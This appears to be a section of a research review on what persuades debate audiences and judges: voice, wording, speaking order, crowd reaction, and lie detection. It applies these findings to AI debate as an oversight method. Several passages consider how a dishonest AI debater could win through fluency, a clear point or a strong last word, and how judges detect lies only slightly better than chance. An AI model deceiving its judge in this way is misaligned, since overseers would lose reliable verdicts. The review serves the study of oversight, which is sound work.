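Winners varied their pitch more than losers, which fits the finding in Denmark that monotonous speakers did poorly. Their faces also showed less joy. Brilman and Scherer suggest that a serious speaker may seem more professional, and that a smile can look like an attempt to hide a weak argument. As in Denmark, the researchers tested many features, 119 in this case, so about six would be expected to pass the 5% significance test by chance. At least 18 passed, but the two members of a team share a result, so they are not independent evidence.

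In Brilman and Scherer's tests, voice alone predicted the winner better than words alone. But the program only counted words in broad categories, such as pronouns and words about emotion, and did not measure what anyone was arguing. The result therefore doesn't show that voters care more about a speaker's voice than about the argument.

The ranking is different in university debating tournaments. Nguyen, Vente and colleagues, in *Acoustic-Prosodic, Lexical and Demographic Cues to Persuasiveness in Competitive Debate Speeches*, analysed 674 speeches that trained judges had scored. Features of the wording accounted for 31% of the variation in scores, and features of the voice for 18%. Speakers who used longer words and fewer fillers such as "um" scored higher. The tournament rules told judges to consider only the strength of the arguments, yet loudness and pitch still predicted their scores.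 Either the voice influenced the judges despite the rules, or people with better arguments also tend to sound better. Sen, Naven and colleagues (2021) studied 717 similar tournament speeches and predicted the judges' scores best when they combined face, voice and words. Either explanation could account for that result too.

### Taking up the other side's points

Measures of voice and appearance leave out how the sides respond to each other, which Zhang and colleagues studied in their 108 Intelligence Squared debates. For each side, they found the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from its opponent's, and called these the side's talking points. In the debate on whether millennials stand a chance, the For side's talking points included "debt" and "boomer", and the Against side's included "economy" and "volunteer". The researchers then measured what share of each side's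 words in the discussion round were its own talking points and what share were its opponent's.

Once the discussion began, both sides used their own talking points less and their opponent's more. The eventual winners cut back on their own points slightly more than the losers did, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Zhang and colleagues also counted "discussion points", which were words absent from the opening statements that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. There were about ten per debate, and winners took up more of their opponent's discussion points than losers did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

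Using an opponent's word could mean agreeing with a point or attacking it. To find out which was more common, three people read the context of 50 discussion points. The opponent challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in seven, and four cases were unclear. In the other 13, the match was invalid, often because the two sides used the same word for different ideas. Zhang and colleagues conclude that winners engage more with what the other side says.

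That is encouraging for AI debate, which depends on debaters pointing out flaws in their opponents' cases. But counting shared words cannot show whether a reply was correct. In the debate on millennials, the Against side said in its opening that 73% of them had volunteered for a non-profit organisation in 2012. The For side later replied that young people volunteer to improve their college applications or because their high school requires it. The For side did not challenge the figure, only what it meant. Its reply may have persuaded many people in the hall, but nobody there could check how many volunteers had those motives.

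Starting positions may also explain part of the pattern. Judging debates by vote swing separates the effect of the discussion from the audience's prior opinion less fully than Zhang and colleagues thought, because the less popular side tends to gain. If less popular sides also spend more time attacking the majority's points, then taking up an opponent's points will correlate with winning even if it persuades nobody. Comparing only debates with similar first votes would be an easy way to check this.

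Zhang and colleagues used these measures to predict the winner of each debate from the data on the others. They were right in 63% of the 105 debates that did not end in a tie, or 65% using only the most useful measures. Predictions based on how many words each side spoke were no better than chance. The 65% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so taking up the opponent's points is only a rough guide to the winner.

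Laughter and applause correctly predicted the winner in 60% of cases, but there were too few debates to distinguish this from 65%. Both sides got similar reactions during the opening statements, but the eventual winners got more laughter in the discussion and more applause at the end. Friendly reactions may sway other people in the hall. It is equally possible that people laugh and clap for a side that has already won them over, in which case the reactions would predict the vote without causing it.

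In Denmark, the side that got more laughter won 6 debates and lost 14. This is weak evidence, since a split at least that uneven comes up by chance about 12% of the time, but it suggests that the effect of laughter varies. A joke may work better on undecided voters than on an opponent's supporters, and few of the Danish jurors were undecided. Kock and colleagues suggested that a debater who jokes may seem insincere, and that the effect might be peculiar to Scandinavians.

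### How a topic comes to count as strong

*Winning on the Merits* tests whether content, as well as style, helps decide debates. Its 118 debates include almost all those Zhang and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent. Its program predicted the winners of 87 debates (73.7%) when it combined linguistic features with an estimate of the strength of each side's topics. It predicted 78 (66.1%) from linguistic features alone and 69 (58.5%) from applause and laughter.

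These figures depend on what "strong" means. The program worked it out as follows:

1. It sorted the sentences of each debate into topics according to the words in them, with about 14 topics per debate.
2. It gave each topic a provisional label for each side, strong or weak. In one version, a topic began as strong for the side that used it more.
3. It learned from the known winners which linguistic features went with winning when a side used them on a strong topic, and which did so on a weak one.
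4. It changed the labels to fit the known winners better, learned the features again, and repeated this until the results settled.

To predict the winner of a new debate, the program found the labels that would most favour For and those that would most favour Against, then picked the side with the higher score. It therefore counted a topic as strong if a side talked about it the way winning sides had talked about their strong topics in other debates, without checking any facts.

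In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, for example, the program labelled the execution of innocent people as a strong topic for abolition and a weak one for the other side. A supporter of abolition said that 4.1% of capital convictions were mistaken. An opponent answered that an innocent person is more likely to die in prison under a life sentence than under a death sentence. "Strong" here means persuasive, whether or not the claims are true, so the labels would be the same if the 4.1% figure were wrong or the opponent's claim were right.

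Topics can also be strong for both sides, and 31% of them were. In a debate on whether the United States should admit 100,000 Syrian refugees, one side said that eight out of ten refugees resettled by one organisation had found work within six months. The other side said that resettling a family in the United States costs about 13 times as much as resettling it closer to its home. Both claims could be true. Each side can choose true facts that favour it, and that choice may sway an audience even if nothing it hears is false.

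The program's 73.7% accuracy is nine debates better than the 66.1% from linguistic features alone, but the size of that gap depends on how the program starts. The researchers tried four ways of assigning the first labels, each with and without a rule that a topic cannot be strong for both sides. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 73.7%. The lowest figure is 80 correct predictions, two more than with linguistic features alone. The differences between the starting methods were not significant, but the headline figure is the highest of eight results.

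We also can't divide the result into 66% for style and 8% for content. The "linguistic" features include numbers, reasoning words, and how often a side replied to its opponent, which all partly reflect the argument. They include laughter and applause too, though removing these lowered the combined accuracy only to 72%. The program also infers a topic's strength partly from the style in which people discuss it.

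The researchers also found that 59.5% of the winners' topics were strong, against 54.5% of the losers'. This comparison is partly circular, because the program had learned its labels from data that included the winner of every debate. In a separate, more informative test, three people read arguments from 20 of the debates without seeing the results and judged how strong each side was on each topic. Among coherent topics, they rated 44.4% as strong for the eventual winners and 30.1% for the losers.

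These ratings are the best evidence in these studies that content matters, because the raters had only the text and did not see the outcome. Their situation was also close to that of a judge who reads an AI debate. But they agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They could respond to good wording as well as good reasons, and nobody asked them to check whether the claims were true. The ratings show that people who read a debate and people who heard it in a hall tend to find the same side's arguments strong, but both groups could make the same mistake about which argument is sound.

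Style without content predicts less in written debates too. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) tested a model on online debates. The model was right 56% of the time using only the style of the text, and 63% when it also used the speaker's identity, compared with 50% by chance. A speaker's identity can reflect many things, including reputation, skill and opinions shared with the audience.

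### Charisma and preparation

Grouping gaze, voice and timing together as charisma does not explain why a side won if a charismatic speaker is simply one who wins people over. Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) point out in *Charisma* that researchers often define charisma by its outcomes in this way. They prefer to define it by what a leader communicates, through values, symbols and emotion. The Danish evidence is mixed on that definition, because energetic and committed speakers usually won, but those who relied on broad values more than their opponents did lost all ten of their debates.

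Even with a clear definition, charisma and good argument would be hard to separate in recordings, because the same preparation can produce both. Debaters who know the subject well hesitate less, can look at the audience instead of at notes, and know which words to stress. They also have better examples ready, can answer unexpected points, and know when to stop questioning a witness. A steady gaze will therefore be correlated with winning even if it doesn't influence any voters.

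A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose voters respond only to the quality of the argument, and the better-prepared side wins 75% of debates. Suppose also that the better-prepared side is the more fluent one in 80% of debates. The more fluent side will then win 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of the time. Predicting winners from fluency alone would be about as accurate as predicting them from the linguistic features in *Winning on the Merits*, even though fluency had no effect on the votes.

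The Danish debates contain some evidence for this explanation. Debaters with a full university degree won ten times and lost twice against debaters without one. The researchers looked up the degrees, so their impressions of a performance could not affect this record. The jurors generally could not know who had a degree, so they were probably not deferring to a title. Kock and colleagues think the graduates were better at supporting a case. Members of parliament, who presumably had more practice at speaking in public, did no better than average. The researchers tested so many features that the 10–2 record could still be luck, and people with degrees may be more confident as well as more knowledgeable.

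Quick thinking could also produce both effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes two studies with 417 participants in total. People who answered easy questions faster seemed more charismatic to their friends, even after the researchers took general intelligence into account. Nobody in these studies took part in a debate, but speed would help a debater with a rebuttal or a closing remark, whether or not the debater was right.

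The recordings suggest that sides tend to gain more votes when they speak with energy, concentrate on one point and answer their opponents. They do not show that the same side would have gained fewer votes with the same arguments and a duller speaker. Differences between the sides may also matter less when both are good. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), people voted before and after debates between AI systems. When both systems performed reasonably well, the voters relied more on their own beliefs about the motion than on the debaters' strategies. Each debate had only three voters, so this finding is tentative.

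Judges who read AI debates do not see the debaters' gaze and gestures or hear their pitch. A dishonest debater can still use a single clear point, a well-chosen example and a strong last word. Fluency may also no longer be a sign of preparation. Human speakers who have not prepared a case often sound unprepared, so listeners have some reason to trust the more fluent side. But a language model can write fluently for whichever answer it has to defend, and when both debaters are copies of the same model, the judge can infer little about which one is right from how well each writes.

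## Experiments on framing, speaking order and crowd reaction

An experiment can estimate how the vote would have gone if the debaters had made the same speeches and nobody had laughed, which a recording alone cannot show. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and show both the same debate, with a single change for one group. The groups' politics, education and prior beliefs then differ only by chance, and researchers can use simple statistics to calculate how much difference in the vote chance is likely to produce. With 75 people in each group and opinion evenly divided, for example, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than 16 percentage points.

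Random assignment also helps with motions that have no agreed answer. Suppose two similar groups hear the same arguments but reach different verdicts because one group also hears fake applause. Some people must then have responded to something irrelevant to the motion, and we can know this without knowing which verdict was right. We still can't tell from the experiment how often applause changes the outcome of real debates.

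### How wording changes the vote

In March 2006, during a dispute over a Dubai company's plans to run American ports, the polling firm Gallup randomly split a sample of adults in half. It asked one half about a bill to "prevent any foreign-owned company" from owning cargo operations at US seaports, and 38% were in favour and 58% opposed. It asked the other half about a bill to "allow only U.S. companies" to own them, and 68% were in favour and 25% opposed. Mystery Pollster's *The Perils of Double Negatives* (2006) points out that the two bills would do the same thing. At least 30 in 100 people, give or take sampling error, would have answered differently to the other version. Gallup's David Moore thought that some people on the phone had missed the word "prevent", and that others had said "oppose" because they opposed foreign ownership.

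A double negative also distorted a poll about the Holocaust. In 1992 the Roper Organization asked Americans whether it seemed possible or impossible that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened, and 22% said it seemed possible. Gallup later asked half of a sample this question and the other half a clearer one, then asked both halves a further question to measure doubt. Its results put the true share of doubters at a fifth of Roper's figure or less, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll*. When Roper repeated its survey in 1994 with better wording, only 1% said it was possible that the extermination never happened, according to the American Historical Association's *Faulty Holocaust Poll Statistics Misleading*. The two Roper polls were 16 months apart and questioned different people, so Gallup's split sample is better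 evidence that the wording caused the high figure.

Wording can also matter when nobody is confused. In a 1941 experiment, 54% of Americans agreed that the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% of a similar group said it should not allow them. "Forbid" may sound harsher than "not allow". Later researchers found the same pattern for some questions, no effect for others and occasionally the reverse, but a meta-analysis found that the pattern holds overall.

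*Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reviews this research and adds a much larger experiment. Before the 2014 city elections in Utrecht, the researchers worked with a voting advice website, where people rate their agreement with 30 policy statements and learn which parties are closest to them. They randomly varied the wording of 16 statements for 31,112 users. For instance, some users read that the city centre should allow the most polluting cars, and others that it should ban them. Average support for the thing in question, on a five-point scale, was 3.08 when the statement used a negative verb such as "ban" and 3.03 when it used the positive wording. Where the negative version used a word such as "not" instead, the averages were 3.00 for the negative wording and 2.98 for the positive.

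These differences are tiny. The effect was larger among users with the least education and political interest, but still only about 0.15 of a point on the five-point scale. Holleman and colleagues report it as a Cohen's d of 0.39, which is the difference in averages divided by a measure of spread. Their figure is that high because they used the spread between statements, which was much smaller than the spread between individual answers. The effect almost disappeared among the most sophisticated users.

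Holleman and colleagues also report that the effect varied strongly between statements, with most values between −0.59 and +0.69 points, but this range seems to describe how much the statements differed in overall popularity. It matches the size of those differences, and their statistical model has no term that would let the effect of wording vary between statements. Their study is therefore a good guide to the average effect of wording but a poor one to its effect on a single motion.

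The effect was so much larger in the Gallup poll because respondents heard an awkward sentence over the phone and had to pick a side. The website's users could reread each statement, had five answers to choose from, and wanted advice they could use. The website's statements were also easier to follow than Gallup's sentence about a bill to prevent foreign ownership.

In a public debate, the motion's wording distorts the vote swing only if it affects the votes before and after the debate differently. A harsh verb that puts off the same people both times lowers support for the motion in both votes and leaves the swing about the same. A confusing motion is a bigger problem, because the debate explains what the motion means. People who misread it at first will correct their votes, and the correction will look like persuasion.

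This may have happened at an Intelligence Squared debate in 2016 on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the writer Andrew Keen argued For. Martine Rothblatt, who runs a biotech company, and James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued Against. Before the debate, 30% of the audience voted For, 41% Against and 29% were undecided. Afterwards, 59% voted For, 30% Against and 11% were undecided, according to VICE.

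Anyone who distrusted AI had to vote for the motion. An attendee who wrote about the evening for IEET, Hughes's own institute, remembered the double negative confusing people. The attendee suspected that some people who opposed AI had first voted Against by mistake and realized by the end that they should vote For. The attendee also thought Hughes and Rothblatt had argued better, and so had some reason to look for another explanation of their defeat.

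The two sides would really have tied if 20% of the audience had misread the motion in the first vote and corrected the mistake in the second. Each of these people would have moved one vote from Against to For without changing their mind, which changes the gap between the sides by two votes. For gained 29 points and Against lost 11, so the gap changed by 40 points, and 20% of the audience would be enough to account for that. The true first vote would then have been 50% For and 21% Against, and each side would have gained nine points.

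That would mean nearly half of the people who first voted Against had meant the opposite. People seem to have made mistakes on this scale in the ports poll, but people who buy a ticket to hear a motion debated have more time to think about it. A smaller amount of confusion is more plausible. If 5% of the audience misread the motion, For's true gain was 24 points and Against's true loss was six, which is still a clear win for For. At least one person changed sides for other reasons. VICE's reporter understood the motion, voted Against as a supporter of AI, and switched to For after hearing the debate.

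### Speaking first and speaking last

The psychologists Norman Miller and Donald Campbell published the classic experiment on speaking order in 1959. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer to put all the plaintiff's material together and all the defence's material together. People received one side's whole case and then the other's, in either order, and gave their opinion. Miller and Campbell also varied the delay between the two cases and the delay between the second case and the judgment.

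| Delay between the cases | Delay before the judgment | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Neither |
| None | A week | First |
| A week | None | Last |
| A week | A week | Neither |

Forgetting could produce this pattern if it is fast at first and slow later, and if the first case makes a slightly stronger impression to begin with. To see how, give a case a force of 100 when it is fresh, 90 once a person has sat through the other side's case, 40 after a week and 36 after two weeks. Then add 10% to whichever case came first. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce all four results:

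- With no delays, the first case has a force of 99 and the second 100, so neither side has an advantage.
- If the judgment comes a week later, both cases have faded to about 40, and the bonus lifts the first to 44.
- If the week falls between the cases, the first has faded to 44 while the second is still at 100.
- With both delays, the forces are about 40 and 40.

Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and memory did not explain their opinions, which is a problem for this account. Forgetting the details of a case may be different from no longer being swayed by it.

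The results in their table do not always hold either. *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, describes studies that the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale collected in the 1950s. Many found an advantage for the first speaker, others found one for the last, and some found no difference.

A public debate is most like the condition in the first row of the table. The two sides speak within minutes of each other and the audience votes straight afterwards, so Miller and Campbell's results would predict little or no order effect. The sides also take turns, so neither presents its whole case before the other begins.

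The record of Intelligence Squared is consistent with that prediction. The For side, which speaks first, won 60 (51%) of the 118 debates in *Winning on the Merits*. This is limited evidence, though, because the margin of error with 118 debates is about nine points either way. The For side's underlying chance of winning could be anywhere from 42% to 60%.

Even a real order effect might change few winners. In 30% of Zhang and colleagues' debates, the margin was under ten points. If those margins are spread evenly between a ten-point Against win and a ten-point For win, each point of that range contains about 1.5% of all debates. An order effect that added two points to For's margin would then reverse about 3% of results, raising For's win rate from 50% to 53%. Distinguishing 53% from 50% would take about a thousand debates.

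The remaining problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that the side supporting the motion always speaks first. Many motions call for a change, and defending a change may be harder than attacking one. If that lowers For's win rate by five points and speaking first raises it by five, the two sides' win rates will be even although both effects are real. Order could also help the first speaker on some topics and the last speaker on others. To separate these possibilities, the organisers would have to toss a coin before each debate to decide which side opens.

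The Danish television debates have the same weakness. Debaters who had the last word when questioning witnesses nearly always won, but this may not show a large recency effect, because nobody assigned the last word to them. They got it by knowing when to stop, and debaters who can do that probably have other skills that could explain their wins.

### Seeing the speakers

The best-known story about image in debates is that people who watched the first televised debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon in 1960 thought Kennedy had won, while people who heard it on the radio preferred Nixon. Even if the story is accurate, it doesn't show that the pictures made the difference, because radio listeners may have lived in different places from television viewers and may already have leaned towards Nixon.

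James Druckman tested the idea in *The Power of Television Images* (2003) by randomly assigning people to watch the debate or only hear it. The viewers were more likely than the listeners to think Kennedy had won, and they relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities. Since both groups heard the same words, the pictures must have caused the difference.

Druckman also found that the viewers learned more from the debate than the listeners did. So removing the picture takes away an influence that may be irrelevant, but it can also make an argument harder to follow.

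### Hearing the crowd

The Intelligence Squared transcripts could not show whether laughter and applause sway anyone, but several experiments have shown that other people's reactions can change how viewers rate a debater.

*Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments. In the first two, people watched either a complete debate or a version without the candidates' one-liners or without the audience's response to them. HuffPost's *When Professional Wrestling Meets Presidential Debate* describes one of these comparisons, which used a 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale. Students who heard the audience laugh at Reagan's jokes were more impressed by his performance than students who heard the same jokes without the laughter.

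The third experiment used the same debate. Participants watched in groups of 15 to 20 and turned a dial to rate the candidates. A line on the screen supposedly showed their group's average rating, but the researchers had programmed it in advance. Participants rated whichever candidate the line favoured, Reagan or Mondale, above the other. In the fourth experiment, people watched the last debate of an ongoing campaign in rooms where the researchers had planted enthusiastic supporters of one candidate, and that candidate got higher ratings.

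Fein and colleagues describe the shifts as large in all four experiments. Fein later told MPR News' *Can Americans live without political theater?* (2011) that such moments can suggest "much more consensus about a particular point than there really is". If this explains the shifts, viewers who are unsure which debater is doing better treat the crowd's reaction as evidence.

Davis, Bowers and Memon (*Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, 2011) thought the experiment with the fake line was too artificial. The participants had watched excerpts of an old debate between candidates they could not vote for, and turning a dial themselves may have made them pay unusual attention to the line. So Davis and colleagues used the live broadcast of the final debate of the 2010 British election.

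The experimenters randomly assigned 150 students to one of two lecture theatres to watch the full 90-minute debate. Both groups saw a moving line, or "worm", that they believed showed the average response of a sample of undecided voters. In fact, an experimenter controlled the line from an office, and a computer program then tilted it in favour of Gordon Brown, the prime minister, in one room and Nick Clegg, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, in the other. When the favoured candidate spoke, the line rose 25% more steeply and fell 25% less steeply than it otherwise would have. The program did the reverse for the other candidates.

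| Who won the debate? | Line favoured Brown | Line favoured Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| David Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The gaps of 38 and 44 points are far larger than chance in the assignment could explain. The line also affected which leader students wanted as prime minister. Just over a third of them had no preference before the debate and only 10% had none afterwards. Most of the undecided moved toward the leader the line favoured. Only 13% were sure that someone had manipulated the line, and the results were the same among those who suspected nothing. The line affected even students who said they disagreed with it.

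The result is less certain than the statistical tests indicate, because they treat the 150 participants as independent when everyone who saw the same line sat in the same room. If a few people laughed at Clegg or groaned at Brown, everybody around them could hear it and may have been influenced. Using several smaller rooms for each version of the line would have dealt with this. Room noise is unlikely to have produced the whole effect, though, since each group favoured the candidate its line favoured.

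A crowd's influence also has limits. Students' preferences before the debate predicted their verdicts even better than the line did. Davis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with clips from a German talent show, in which a negative line lowered viewers' ratings but a positive line did not raise them.

Real laughter is subtler than a line across the screen, and it seems to have a smaller effect. Stewart, Dye and Senior (2024), in *Laughter and effective presidential leadership*, removed less than six seconds of audience laughter from a news story about Reagan that ran nearly six minutes. They showed each of 283 students the original, a version with quieter laughter or a version with none. Reagan's average warmth score was 25.9 with the laughter and 23.6 without it. Laughter accounted for only about 3% of the variation in these scores, and it made no clear difference to how competent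 he seemed. In a second study, with older participants, Stewart and colleagues found that laughter did not affect how charismatic he seemed.

They also point out that Fein and colleagues' recordings did not separate laughter from applause, or from the moderator's own reaction to Reagan. Most of these experiments asked people to rate a politician, whereas an audience at a public debate votes on a motion. Stewart and colleagues mention one experiment closer to that case, in which listeners heard a speech on imprisonment and probation with either enthusiastic applause or polite clapping and a few jeers. The listeners tended to treat the crowd's approval as a sign that the speaker was right.

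Together, the experiments give stronger evidence than the transcripts did that friendly laughter helps a side win, but they do not show how many votes it adds.

### What can still affect a judge who only reads

Reading an AI debate alone removes the effect that Druckman found and most of the crowd's influence. Some of that influence can remain in the transcript, as in the Intelligence Squared transcripts, which mark where people laughed. It can also return if several judges work on the same debate and can see each other's votes or a running average of their ratings, which would put them in much the same position as the students who watched the worm.

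*The Unbearable Lightness of Debating* (Kugler and Goethals, 2008) describes experiments in which news accounts of what to expect from a debate changed how people rated the candidates afterwards. People who enjoy thinking hard responded to accounts that gave a complicated reason why a candidate's apparent weakness might help, but not to simple predictions of success. Other people responded only to the simple predictions. Knowing that one AI system is newer or more capable than the other might influence a judge in a similar way.

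A transcript still has a speaking order, because one debater's statement has to come first and another's last. A judge who reads everything in one sitting and decides at once matches the first row of Miller and Campbell's table, where order made no difference. A judge who reads the opening statements and then the replies a week later is closer to the third row, where the last speaker had the advantage. If the honest debater speaks first in a random half of the debates, order will help and hurt it equally often. Order may still cause wrong verdicts in individual debates, but those errors will not favour one side.

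The wording of the question affects a reader as much as a listener. A misunderstood question decided one of Irving and Askell's informal trials. A reader can reread a confusing sentence, but if every judge reads the same misleading question, many may make the same mistake, and adding more judges will not remove it.

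## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Most motions in public debates have no known correct answer, so evidence on whether truth helps a debater has to come from other settings. There, researchers know what is true because they asked a speaker to lie, set a problem with a provable answer, or could look up the disputed fact.

### Telling lies from truths

In a lie-detection experiment, people make true and false statements, and strangers say which are which. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, about 40 people without training or equipment each judged 16 statements, most of them under a minute long. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

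The judges believed 61% of the true statements and about 52% of the lies, so being true raised a statement's chance of being believed by only nine percentage points. Fewer than one in seven groups judged more than 60% of statements correctly, and the best group reached 73%. People who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

Unlike these people, the judge of an AI debate can compare an honest debater with a dishonest one. Bond and DePaulo's data allow a rough estimate of how much this would help. In their studies, truths seemed more honest than lies by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If the apparent honesty of truths and of lies follows two bell curves of equal width, a judge who hears one of each and picks the more honest-seeming speaker will be right about 57% of the time, which is only a little better than 54%.

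Seeing the speaker adds very little to judges' accuracy. Judges who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, those who only heard the speaker 53%, and those who had both 54%. In experiments that compared formats directly, people did better with a transcript than with silent video, and about as well as they did with sound. Someone who reads an AI debate therefore loses little accuracy without a face or voice to study.

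A more recent experiment supports this. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, asked 14 people to describe one bad experience they had had and one they had made up. Then 246 participants each judged eight of these accounts, as video, sound or text. The format made no clear difference. Participants believed 59% of the true accounts and 62% of the invented ones. This shows no sign of an advantage for truth, though with only 28 accounts in the pool, a few convincing liars could have produced the slightly higher rate for invented accounts.

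People may do so badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to find. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested this by comparing how strongly each behaviour correlates with lying and with being judged a liar. Liars give somewhat fewer details, for example. The amount of detail has a correlation of −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with being judged a liar, so people are using a real but weak sign. In surveys around the world, people say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact had only a small effect on whom they disbelieved. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong signs, and that they fail mainly because liars and honest people look so similar. If so, teaching judges a better list of signs would do little good.

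Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts the statistics behind that analysis, because behaviours cluster together and treating them separately can mislead. But Levine agrees that manner is a poor guide to honesty, and adds that it leads judges into systematic errors. Some honest people, including some autistic people, come across as deceptive, and some liars are confident and friendly.

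Bond and DePaulo found similar effects. In silent video, judges believed 47% of statements by speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed, compared with 54% for other speakers. In experiments that varied preparation time, judges found prepared statements more truthful than unprepared ones and had more trouble telling which prepared statements were lies. The judge of a debate between two fluent language models should expect lies to be similarly hard to detect.

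The 54% figure also depends on the proportion of statements that are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data, focusing on the even mix of truths and lies in nearly all these experiments. People tend to believe what they hear, which makes them more accurate when most speakers are honest. At the rates Bond and DePaulo found, judges would be right about 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true, and about 49% if nine in ten were false. In a debate between an honest and a dishonest AI, half of the speakers defend a falsehood, so trusting speakers in general doesn't help the judge.

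Listeners tell lies from truth more accurately when they know something about the subject. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports Levine's summary of several experiments in which useful background information raised accuracy to as much as 75%. In a 2001 study that Levine also cites, students scored close to chance on most interviews but 69% on interviews about issues on their own campus. These are favourable examples chosen by a supporter of the approach, but even 69% is far above what people achieve by watching a stranger's behaviour.

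Levine argues that background knowledge lets a listener check what a speaker says. A listener can count the details in a story without knowing anything about the subject, but needs that knowledge to judge whether each detail fits the facts. Levine gives the example of an article that reports 36% accuracy in detecting lies. Any reader can see that the score is poor, but someone who knows the field will also notice that it is about three standard deviations below the usual result and wonder whether something went wrong. Levine therefore advises interviewers to investigate before interviewing.

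### Arguments that listeners can check

A listener can check the answers to some problems without outside knowledge. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, which almost anyone can confirm by adding 5 cents to the bat's $1.05. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) used this problem, two others like it, and a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because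 they aren't told whether Linda is married.

After people answered, the researchers showed them a short argument that an earlier participant had written for the opposing answer, and let them change their answers. In one version, everyone saw an argument for each answer.

| Problem and arguments shown | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball and two similar problems; one opposing argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
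| Logic puzzle; one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Logic puzzle; one opposing argument, picked at random from several | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
| Logic puzzle; arguments for both answers | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |

The published totals of a public debate leave out these conversion rates. Across the four versions, the true side converted about 43% of its opponents and the false side converted none. Nearly everyone who switched in the second version could explain why the new answer was right. Those who had been most confident in the wrong answer were no less likely than others to give it up.

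Trouche and colleagues tested whether the argument for "yes" had persuaded people only because it sounded clever. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which made "cannot be determined" the correct answer and the old argument for "yes" invalid. Of 26 people who had the right answer, only one switched after reading that argument, so people were responding to the logic and not just to the wording.

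Verdicts can still be inaccurate when true claims persuade much better than false ones. The last version in the table is the most like a debate, since people read both sides, and 26 of the 55 people (47%) ended with the right answer. Every conversion was to the right answer, but only five people had started with it, and more than half of the others did not follow or accept a correct two-sentence proof.

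Discussion did better than a single written argument. In another of their experiments, 87 students solved the logic puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In all 11 groups where at least one member had solved it alone, the whole group adopted the right answer. In five of them a single student convinced everyone else, and in four the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers left out one further group, which understood the logic but disputed the premise that everyone is either married or unmarried, arguing that a widowed person might be neither.

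Some students may have agreed with their group's answer without understanding it. When they later worked alone on two new puzzles of the same type, 39% got both right, which is more than the 22% who had solved the first puzzle alone but well below the 63% whose groups had reached the right answer.

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) repeated the exercise with 12 larger groups, averaging 19 students. In half of the groups, students could talk to their neighbours, while in the other half they could only look at their neighbours' answers. The right answers spread quickly through discussion, in one group from two of its 14 students. Seeing neighbours' answers alone produced no clear benefit. In one discussion group nobody had solved the problem beforehand, and the group stayed wrong to the end.

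A correct argument also persuades more people when it is complete. In another experiment, Claidière and colleagues gave some people a full argument for the answer to the logic puzzle and others a fragment, such as a remark that Linda's marital status made no difference. About 50% of those who had been wrong accepted the full argument, compared with 22% for the fragment. Both were correct, so the difference came from how much work the reader had to do. An honest AI debater with a strict word limit could lose for this reason, especially if the wrong answer takes fewer words to defend.

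### What has to be true for truth to win

Psychologists call a problem of this kind "demonstrable". It has an answer that people can prove from ideas they already share, and the person who knows the answer has the ability, motivation and time to show the others. Trouche and colleagues chose such problems to see how far argument could outweigh confidence.

Confidence matters more when these conditions are weaker. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. They also point out that some people pick the right answer on multiple-choice tests by luck and cannot explain it. On general knowledge questions, where there may be nothing to work out, researchers can largely reproduce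 a group's decision by weighting each member's opinion by their confidence.

An honest AI debater can be in the same position as someone who guessed the right answer. In an experiment, researchers may tell it which answer is correct without checking that it knows why, so it may have to defend the truth without being able to prove it.

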